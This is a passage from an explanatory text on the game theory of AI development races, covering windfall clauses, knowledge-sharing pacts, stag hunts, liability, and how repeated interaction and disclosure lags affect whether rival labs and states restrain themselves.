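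Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second lab can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and it would then gain roughly *s* − Δ by winning. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It will accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

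Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let *w* measure how much labs dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. The labs then behave as if their enmity were

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*)

With *w* = 0.4, a pledge to give away 87% of the prize cuts the enmity in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, and the leader can now adopt full safety. Its payoff, counting both what it keeps and what it gives away, rises from 0.2 to about 0.65 because it is no longer likely to lose everything in a disaster.

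To guarantee full safety, labs that sign before they know who is ahead must pledge the whole prize. In the main example, with two labs and an enmity of 0.5, signing is still worthwhile if *w* is no more than about 0.4. The limit rises as competition becomes more dangerous, for example with more labs or greater enmity. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no lab gives up anything while another stays out. However, one lab's refusal can then block the agreement.

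The formula also implies that the clause reduces racing only if the money goes to something that the losing labs value too. If labs care only about their own profits, money given away is worth nothing to them, so *w* = 1. The two factors containing τ then cancel, so the clause makes the prize smaller without affecting safety, and the labs compete just as hard for what is left.

The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are also too low to reduce the risk much. In the main example with *w* = 0.4, giving away a tenth of the prize would reduce the average chance of disaster only from about 23% to 22%. A pledge of half, which their brackets approach but never reach, would reduce it to about 15%. A clause meant to slow a race would therefore have to take far more from the winner than one meant to fund retraining.

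### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues call an early clause credible because labs would rarely want to abandon it after learning who was ahead, since it still protects them from disaster. Once a lab has won safely, it has already avoided disaster and can only lose money by paying. They acknowledge that a winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

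The AI researcher Jan Leike made a similar objection in a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagined that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. Under the brackets above, and with a world product of $268 trillion, the company would owe only about $1.7 trillion, but that would still be an enormous incentive to find a loophole. Leike doubted that a contract drafted on a budget of perhaps $10 million could withstand that much legal spending. A reader replied that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns and that beyond some point the judge and the evidence matter more.

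The law may not offer much protection even without such an attack. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis by a law student, warns that English courts' usual way of calculating damages is unlikely to compensate the party that should have received the money, which could make such a clause practically unenforceable there. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies may evade their commitments, that careful drafting cannot completely solve the problem, and that taxation might be preferable overall. A government can enforce a tax, but the clause does not need a political majority and can send money abroad.

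Even if the winning company pays what it owes under a windfall clause, it may not give up much power. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers by increasing the wealth and influence they effectively control. Managers would then have more to gain from winning, so the clause could intensify the race it was meant to calm. This objection would be weaker if a body independent of the winning company controlled the money.

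### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could compensate the laggard during the race instead of after it, perhaps by paying it to stay out. Stafford and Trager show how such a deal between two states can fail. While the laggard does no research, the leader's advantage grows, until the laggard would be too far behind to race even if the payments stopped. The leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly beforehand, while it still has a chance, so a leader that expects this will stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the start, so the two never reach an agreement. Deals fail this way mainly when discoveries come quickly, and payments can work in some other cases. A single large payment at the start fails because the laggard can take the money and race.

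Stafford and Trager therefore examine a pact in which the leading state shares knowledge and the laggard, in return, does no research. Both states begin with a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and at some unknown point a further discovery will produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes their strategic position. Research costs money and sometimes causes failures that harm both states. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, they race from then on.

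When the leader shares its discoveries, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer failures. Sharing is a sacrifice for the leader, because a discovery it shares is worth only half as much to it as one it keeps. It has a reason to go on sharing because the laggard always stays close enough to resume the race.

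Whether both states accept the pact depends on how far apart they are. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. Other assumptions give a wider range, and nobody has worked out how to count "discoveries" in practice, so two governments can't use the result to work out how many months apart they would need to be for the pact to hold.

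When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard always prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares knowledge to avoid the accidents the laggard might cause. When ordinary discoveries are worth too much, there is no gap at which both states would accept the pact, so they race.

Higher stakes in the final breakthrough can instead make the pact possible. In the main example, the winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. If the loser loses only 1, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would accept it even when close behind, but losing is not bad enough to make the leader give up its discoveries. The value of AI along the way and the stakes of the final breakthrough can therefore have opposite effects on cooperation, and a forecast that AI will become "more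 important" is not enough to predict which will dominate.

Nobody has to enforce this pact after one side has won, because neither side owes the other anything from then on. The leader keeps its last discovery, and the laggard takes a loss in every later period. In the example, the laggard gives up its chance of avoiding that loss, which is 4 per period, in return for discoveries worth 0.45 each per period and savings on research and accidents. It accepts because it would probably lose the race anyway. A government that expected its rival to use the breakthrough to dominate it permanently might value the loss at far more than 4 and refuse.

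Stafford and Trager draw a historical parallel with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within a decade, and the United States and the Soviet Union strengthened the promises of civilian technology after such states objected to their draft. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread, and some research finds that civilian assistance made states more likely to seek weapons. The nuclear powers had already "won" in the sense that they had bombs when they made these promises, but they still had a reason to keep their word because other states could build bombs too. The winner of an AI race might not face that threat if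 it could prevent anyone else from catching up.

Labs could share knowledge more completely by publishing every advance in capability as soon as they made it. In Gan's model, this slows them to the speed they would choose if they decided together, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research moves all of them closer to the danger. This arrangement, again, doesn't rely on a winner keeping a promise. But a lab that delayed publishing or kept some research private would regain a head start. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published, and Gan leaves their response out of the model.

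## When a shared disaster deters a race and when it does not

When labs keep their advances to themselves, one lab's decision to race may barely change the risk of disaster. If so, even the prospect of a terrible disaster gives that lab little reason to hold back.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing is worth 10 to a lab because it improves the lab's chance of winning. The chance of a disaster is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and zero if neither does. If its rival is already racing, a lab that also races gains 10 but raises the chance of disaster from 15% to 20%. If the lab would lose 100 in a disaster, that added risk amounts to an average loss of 5, so it races. If it would lose 300, the added risk amounts to an average loss of 15, so it holds back.

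In symbols, a lab with a racing rival holds back only if

(*q*₂ − *q*₁)*L* > *G*

*L* is the lab's loss from a disaster, *G* is its gain from racing, *q*₂ is the chance of disaster if both labs race, and *q*₁ is the chance if only the rival races. The left side is the expected loss that the lab prevents by not racing, which can be much smaller than the expected loss it faces if both race. With *L* at 100, the lab faces an expected loss of 20 but can prevent only 5 of it.

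If the chance of disaster is 20% whether one lab races or both do, a second lab adds no risk by joining the race, so no loss is large enough to deter it. If a disaster meant a loss of a million for that lab, its average loss would be 200,000 whether or not it joined, so it would still race for the extra 10.

A lab has more influence over the chance of disaster when its rival is holding back. In the original example, racing would raise that chance from zero to 15%, so the lab holds back if the loss, *L*, is above about 67. The size of *L* determines which game the two labs are in.

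| Loss to each lab | One racer brings a 15% risk, two bring 20% | One racer or two bring a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Both race and both gain | Both race and both gain |
| 50 to 67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| 67 to 200 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Above 200 | Both hold back | Stag hunt |

A large enough loss from a disaster ends the race if a second lab's racing adds to the danger. If it adds nothing, a large loss only makes joint restraint possible, and each lab still races if it expects the other to. This situation is called a stag hunt, and it also arises in models of races that unfold over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that a firm facing high risk prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said something similar about a pause.

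### Whether the dangers add up

Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Conitzer attended an October 2026 event on the subject, organised by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, where some people described the decision to start the process as a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed.

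Conitzer's game shows how both could be right. Starting the process is worth 1 to the player that starts it and nothing to the other, but it also does expected damage *r* to each player. If neither starts it, both get 0. The table gives one player's payoffs, assuming for now that two processes do twice the damage of one.

| Expected damage | Both start | It starts alone | Only the other starts | Result |
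|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | A worthwhile race |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| *r* = 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Stag hunt |

The last two rows have the same *r* but different results. When joining in adds to the damage, a player whose rival has started gets −3/2 by staying out and −2 by joining in, so it stays out. When joining in does not add to the damage, the player gets −1/2 by joining in instead of −3/2 by staying out, so it joins in.

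Conitzer compares the last row to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it burns down whatever the other does, so the other might as well light some too. Each would be better off if neither lit any, and doing nothing seems the natural choice, so it is odd that both would end up burning candles. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The tenants always lit small candles safely, and then one day the shop has only large ones. AI companies are likewise used to pressing ahead with less dangerous systems and may expect one another to continue. Conitzer adds that a clearly defined red line could make going further a deliberate choice rather than a gradual drift.

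Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes, and much depends on the cause of the disaster. If all labs control their models with the same flawed method, one lab's system may be enough to cause the disaster, and a second lab adds little risk. If disasters come from separate mistakes, such as a careless test or a stolen model, each additional lab adds its own risk.

Even when labs' mistakes are independent, each additional careless lab adds less to the total risk if the disaster can happen only once. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) places airline security, computer networks and vaccination in this category. Suppose each careless lab has an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster that ends the race for everybody. One more lab's carelessness makes a difference only if none of the others causes the disaster. A lab's own carelessness therefore raises the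 total risk by 10.8 percentage points if it has two careless rivals, 9.2 points if it has three, and only 3 points if it has ten. If the lab would lose 100 in a disaster and gains 10 from being careless, it should be careful when it has two careless rivals but not when it has three.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, find that the incentive to invest in protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. When the parties are identical, their model has two equilibria for a wide range of costs and risks, one in which all of them invest and one in which none does.

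### A race that both sides could avoid

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries and assume that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Each country picks either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both pick the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

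If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost *k*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Leaving this cost aside, accelerating improves a country's expected payoff by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

whatever the other country does. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, accelerating gives a country an extra 25% chance of the extra 80, so *g* is 20.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline must weigh this gain against all of *k*, because nobody suffers that loss unless the country itself accelerates. It accelerates if *k* is 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but keeps to the baseline if *k* is 30. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes stable once the perceived loss from acceleration exceeds the first-mover gain.

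But joint acceleration is also stable. If the rival accelerates, a country bears *k* whatever it does, so it loses 20 by holding back, even if *k* is 1,000. The model has the same structure as Conitzer's flammable house.

A larger cost does reduce the trust that cooperation requires. The trust threshold is *g*/*k*, so a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 67% when *k* is 30, above 10% when *k* is 200 and above 2% when *k* is 1,000. A country that fears a worse disaster can therefore find restraint worth trying even if it thinks its rival will probably race, but not if it is certain that its rival will.

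Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer version in which AGI may arrive in any of a series of rounds and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint can then be stable even if *k* is less than *g*, provided that a country earns more in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating alone. With *g* at 20 and *k* at 10, it has to earn at least 1.1 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. A slower country would not obviously earn more from ordinary progress, although it might have fewer accidents or put AI to use more widely.

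Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the shared loss, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated, so joint acceleration would no longer be stable.

### Four strategic situations

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state's restraint reduces the danger from a racing rival. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with no risk of disaster. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states equally. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of disaster, because the state that pauses might win instead of its racing rival.

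The model has four main quantities:

- the frontrunner's lead in capability
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- *C*, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- σ, the degree of technological uncertainty

Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If its rival is racing, a state that also races raises its chance of winning from 18% to 50% and the chance of disaster only from 12.3% to 15%. So it will pause only if *C* is above about 8.9, meaning that losing control is almost nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival is pausing, racing would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%, so the state will pause if *C* is above about 1.6.

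The formulas in the paper's appendix give similar limits for when one state is ahead of another. Together, these limits separate four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption (both race) | Trust (a stag hunt) | Subversion (only the laggard races) | Safe Harmony (both pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
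| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability on this scale. If a laggard that is 0.2 behind races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. It will still probably lose, but the improvement can be worth the risk to the laggard even when the frontrunner, which will probably win anyway, prefers to be safe.

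A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If it falls from 1 to 0.7, the limits for two evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A higher σ has a similar effect, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the limits to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one. A higher σ makes a pause easier because extra speed is worth less when luck matters more.

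Roussel and colleagues inferred the 15% risk from expert surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In their model, the same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a different estimate would change both the danger of racing and the incentive to race. The model also assumes that the race ends as soon as one state wins, which may make restraint look more effective than it is. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. A careful winner would then prevent less of the danger, unless it could stop the loser.

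### How the disaster can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger disaster does not deter the race at all. Two states are competing to deploy AGI, and the contest ends when one of them does. The AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it, which pays a cost *I*, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a disaster costing *D*. In the simplest case the other state gets no share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

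Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The follower suffers the same disaster even though it deployed nothing. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's leaves π*V* − *I*, so *D* does not affect which position is better.

Take *V* = 100, *I* = 20 and π = 80%.

| Cost of disaster to each | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
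| 1,000 | −140 | −200 | 60 |

In the second row, both states would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. But a state that expects its rival to deploy will still race, because it expects to lose 140 by racing and 200 by holding back. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". With these figures, a state does better by leading than by following when *V* is above 25. The leader expects to gain overall only when *V* is above 50 if the disaster causes a loss of 100, or above 275 if it causes a loss of 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

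Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −(1 − π)*D*, so the disaster term no longer cancels out when the state compares attacking with waiting. With the same figures and a loss of 1,000 from disaster, the state would attack only if victory were worth more than 275.

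The cancellation also depends on both states being equally likely to deploy safely. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It would then expect its lead to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which raises the advantage of leading from 60 to 70 if a disaster means a loss of 100, and to 160 if the loss is 1,000. Tan calls this addition a "saviour premium". If each state believes it is the safer one, a worse potential disaster makes both hurry, although they cannot both be right. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race.

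The premium can also be negative. If the state thought its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 90%, it would lose 100 on average by following and 140 by leading, so it would let the rival go first. Greater confidence in a rival's safety could slow a race even if neither side's AGI had become safer.

### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a private liability, which would affect the leader's choice between leading and following because the leader alone would pay it if its AGI turned out to be unsafe. Tan recommends a liability of 2*D*, twice what each state would lose in a disaster. The leader would suffer its own loss whether it led or followed, so that loss does not affect its choice, and the liability has to equal the combined losses of both states. In the example with *D* at 1,000, a liability of 2,000 would make the leader wait until *V* reached 525,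 the point at which deployment stops being a loss for the two states combined.

Nobody could collect such a payment after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Tan therefore suggests that an independent custodian hold the money beforehand and that the developer forfeit it for deploying AGI without independent safety certification. In the formula, by contrast, the leader pays only if its AGI is unsafe. If the leader were certain to forfeit the money for uncertified deployment, 400 would deter it as much as a 20% chance of losing 2,000. But nobody could raise even this smaller amount if *D* were the ruin of the whole world. Tan accepts that the full liability would be impossible to pay in that case and sees smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. A leader might also accept losing its deposit in exchange for permanent dominance.

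Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, perhaps through a windfall clause. If the follower received half the benefits, leading would never be better than following, because the leader would get the same benefits and also pay for deployment. For the states to wait until *V* reached 525, the follower would need about 48% of the benefits. If the disaster cost 100 instead of 1,000, a one-third share would be enough to delay deployment until the two states together would break even. A worse disaster therefore requires a larger share for the follower, and the follower has to believe it will receive that share.

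Gan's main scenario, in which three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, gives a rough idea of what each remedy could achieve. If each lab had to count all the danger its own research created, much as full liability would require, the chance would fall to 33%. If the labs shared the prize, so that it no longer depended on speed, the chance would fall to 12%. Both changes together would lower it to 6%. Prize-sharing is not always the stronger remedy, though. In a version of the scenario where racing carries a 25% risk, it achieves about 69% of the possible reduction, against 81% for making labs count the full danger.

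### Where the models part

Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to the stage of the race. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that are deciding whether to start racing, while Tan considers states that are already racing and assume the others will accelerate.

But the shared harm, *k*, cancels out in the RAND model too. A country whose rival accelerates bears *k* whichever strategy it picks, so the size of *k* doesn't affect its choice. Abraham and colleagues find room for cooperation because the countries in their model can also both hold back, whereas in Tan's comparison between leader and follower, somebody always deploys.

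| Model | Effect of one side's restraint if the other races | Can both hold back? | Effect of a very large shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None on the shared danger | Yes | Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers the danger | Yes | Both sides pause |
| Tan | None on the shared danger | No | No effect on who moves first |

Tan's conclusion also depends on how much waiting improves safety. The model assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research time, but it compares leading and following at a single moment, when the chance of safety is the same for both. Suppose a state can delay the first deployment by a year by holding back, and research in that year raises the chance of safety from 80% to 90%. With *D* at 1,000, the state would lose 140 on average by deploying now but only 100 by waiting, even if its rival were then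 certain to win. It should wait whenever *D* is above 600, so the size of the disaster matters again.

One state's restraint gains almost no time if its rival is ready to deploy tomorrow, but it could gain a good deal if the rival is rushing mainly because it fears being beaten, or relies on copying the leader's discoveries. The cancellation is therefore most convincing near the end of a close race and least convincing years earlier. None of the three papers estimates how much one state's restraint would lower the danger, so it is hard to say which of them best describes the present race.

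### Acting on perceived danger

States and labs can only respond to the danger as they see it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which brings a moratorium closer to being in each state's interest. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, and a poll from the same year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also mention that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023 and that several governments then set up AI safety institutes.

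This is good evidence of concern, but a state can grow more afraid of losing control and of losing the race at the same time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause depends on how the harm from losing control compares with the winner's advantage, so evidence that one of them is rising is not enough to predict a pause.

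Two countries may also judge the same danger differently. In the earlier RAND example, where accelerating gains a country 20, suppose one country puts the shared cost at 30 and the other puts it at 10. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the more worried country knows this, it accelerates too. Restraint therefore requires each country to be worried enough and to believe that the other is too.

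Rendall and colleagues point out that past arms races carried the risks of falling behind and of war, but not the risk of losing control to AI. They say it is crucial for policymakers to recognise this. Better evidence might persuade policymakers who overlook the danger, but it would do less to persuade any who already accept it and think losing the race is worse. Those policymakers would need some assurance about what would happen to them if they lost.

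Even specialists who agree that the danger is serious may be thinking of different disasters. At the October 2026 event, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. Its members' suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so widely because the members imagined different results. Some may have pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, and others systems that run their own factories or think in ways people cannot follow. Two governments could likewise sign a statement about "catastrophic risk" while having different disasters in mind.

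Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating, because a higher estimate of *D* still cancels, and it increases the saviour premium if each side thinks itself safer. Tan expects such a warning to work only if it leads governments to impose liability or share the prize. But in the RAND model, an accident that raised both countries' estimates of the shared cost from 10 to 30 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the countries could agree to hold back without any change in the prize. The lesson they drew from the accident would matter as well as how much it frightened them. An accident that showed a lab how its own haste adds to the danger would give it a reason to slow down, but one that it blamed entirely on a rival's incompetence might make it hurry.

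Good news about safety can speed up a race, because labs that see less danger have less reason to go slowly. In Gan's main scenario, if safety research became 25% more productive and the three labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

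## How restraint can last, and what rivals must know about each other

In most of the games so far, two labs or states choose once. Real labs set their pace month after month, and each can respond to what the others have done.

### Why the next round matters

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if it defects alone, 0 if it cooperates alone and 1 if both defect. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so the labs can expect to play five. Each lab cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, a rule called a grim trigger. A lab that keeps cooperating can expect 3 in each of five rounds, or 15. A lab that defects immediately can expect 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 9. Neither has a reason to defect first, even though no court or regulator enforces cooperation.

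If the chance of another round is only 40%, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation fails. In the notation of the five conditions, the chance of another round has to be at least

(*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

which is 50% here. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change this fraction. But if only the payoff for defecting alone rises, from 5 to 11, the labs need an 80% chance of another round.

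Impatience has the same effect as a low chance of meeting again. If a lab sees an 80% chance of another round but values that round's payoffs at only 60% of today's, it counts them at 48% (0.8 × 0.6) and defects. A lab that may run out of money within a year has little reason to value good relations after that.

A known final round does more damage, because nobody can retaliate after it and so both labs defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters can avoid this by hiding the number of rounds, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) does in its AI race. Labs don't know how long their race will last either, but if two labs both expected the next model to settle it, they would face something close to a known final round.

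Retaliation also depends on noticing the offence. If the other lab notices each defection with probability *q*, restraint can last only if *q* is at least 25% when the chance of another round is 80%, or at least 67% when that chance is 60%. Slow detection also raises the minimum chance of another round needed for restraint to last, from 50% to 71% if a lab can defect for two rounds before its rival finds out.

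The injured lab must also be willing to carry out its threat. In the prisoner's dilemma it would be, because a lab facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If joint defection is a disaster worth −3 to each lab, the game is chicken and the injured lab would rather cooperate. Making joint defection worse can therefore remove this particular threat. Even under the best conditions for retaliation, permanent defection by both labs remains an equilibrium, because a lab gains nothing by cooperating with a rival that never will.

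### Two labs that can change speed

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh apply this reasoning to AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two labs each choose at every moment how fast to increase their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can permanently end both labs' profits, and the danger can grow as the lab gets further above the threshold. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

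A lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Each lab's profits grow at rate α − β if both race, and at the slower but safe rate *g*(α − β) if both pace.

The danger in a race rises as the models move further from the threshold, so it is hard to compare with a growth rate. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate an "effective hazard", the constant rate of danger that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the labs as one with the rising danger. They compare this rate with two cutoffs.

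The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each lab gets when both race instead of pace. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a lab gives up if it paces while its rival races. It is larger because the rival's progress erodes the lab's profits at rate β whether or not the lab slows down.

With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3 on future profits, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

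| Effective hazard | What the labs prefer | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both do better if both race | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both do better if both pace, but neither gains by slowing down against a committed racer | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | A leader gains by slowing down even against a committed racer | Pacing only |

When the effective hazard is 0.9 and two labs are level, pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each lab per unit of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 0.345. Both labs therefore prefer pacing. But pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, so neither lab gains by switching strategy alone.

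A leader might still race if its rival is committed to racing. Suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time and keeps racing, so the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that this slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader therefore races, although the difference is only about 1.5%.

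If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 and the leader would choose it. The two cases are identical until the labs are level, so the leader's choice now depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do then. Unlike in Tan's model, the shared disaster still affects the comparison, because a leader that slows down here at least postpones the danger.

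The threat of retaliation can also sustain pacing. Under a grim trigger, both labs pace, but if either departs, they race forever. This can sustain permanent pacing if pacing is worth at least as much to each lab as a race and the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, a lab would not want to carry out the threat, so the threat would not be believable.

However, labs that reward and punish each other's past behaviour may not choose the safest path. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the labs take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. This form of cooperation exposes everyone, including the labs, to more danger than pacing would.

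Labs far above the threshold keep racing instead of pausing, because their models would remain dangerous until safety caught up, which would mean a long wait without growth.

### Patience, safety progress and hidden models

Patience favours pacing when the danger grows with distance above the threshold, because patient labs care more about the later, more dangerous part of a race. In the worked case, halving the discount rate to 1.5 would raise the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.26, above the upper cutoff. If the danger were the same everywhere above the threshold, patience would make no difference.

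Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because labs give up less growth by staying on the threshold. Suppose the danger above the threshold is a constant 0.45. With *g* at 0.5, that is below the lower cutoff and the labs race. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the danger exceeds both and only pacing remains. Gan found the opposite, that labs responded to more productive safety research by speeding up. But Gan's labs accept some risk and use part of any safety gain to go faster, whereas these labs have a path with no risk, and safety progress makes that path more profitable.

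Labs usually have models that they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. Deployed models earn the profits and create the danger. A rival sees a model only when it is deployed, so a lab that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. It keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

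If the danger is below the lower cutoff, labs can't sustain pacing whatever the lag. If it is always above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because a lab does better by pacing even if its rival races. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the same α, β, *g* and discount rate as before, and a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is stable if the lag is no more than about 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing lab needs to gain one unit of capability. If the danger is 0.6, the lag can be no more than about 0.09, so labs that are less afraid need to see each other's work much sooner.

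Fudenberg and Koh infer that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the lab, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten or remove the lag. But joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in the model, so earlier disclosure doesn't guarantee that labs will pace.

The model assumes that there are only two labs and that both know how dangerous each level of capability is. If they disagreed about the danger, like the two countries in the RAND example, the less worried lab might race even if each could monitor the other well. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the labs do. In practice, labs fund much of the research that raises it, so a lab could move staff and computing power into safety during a slowdown, or cut safety work to race faster. The model is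 too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that labs count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When better monitoring backfires

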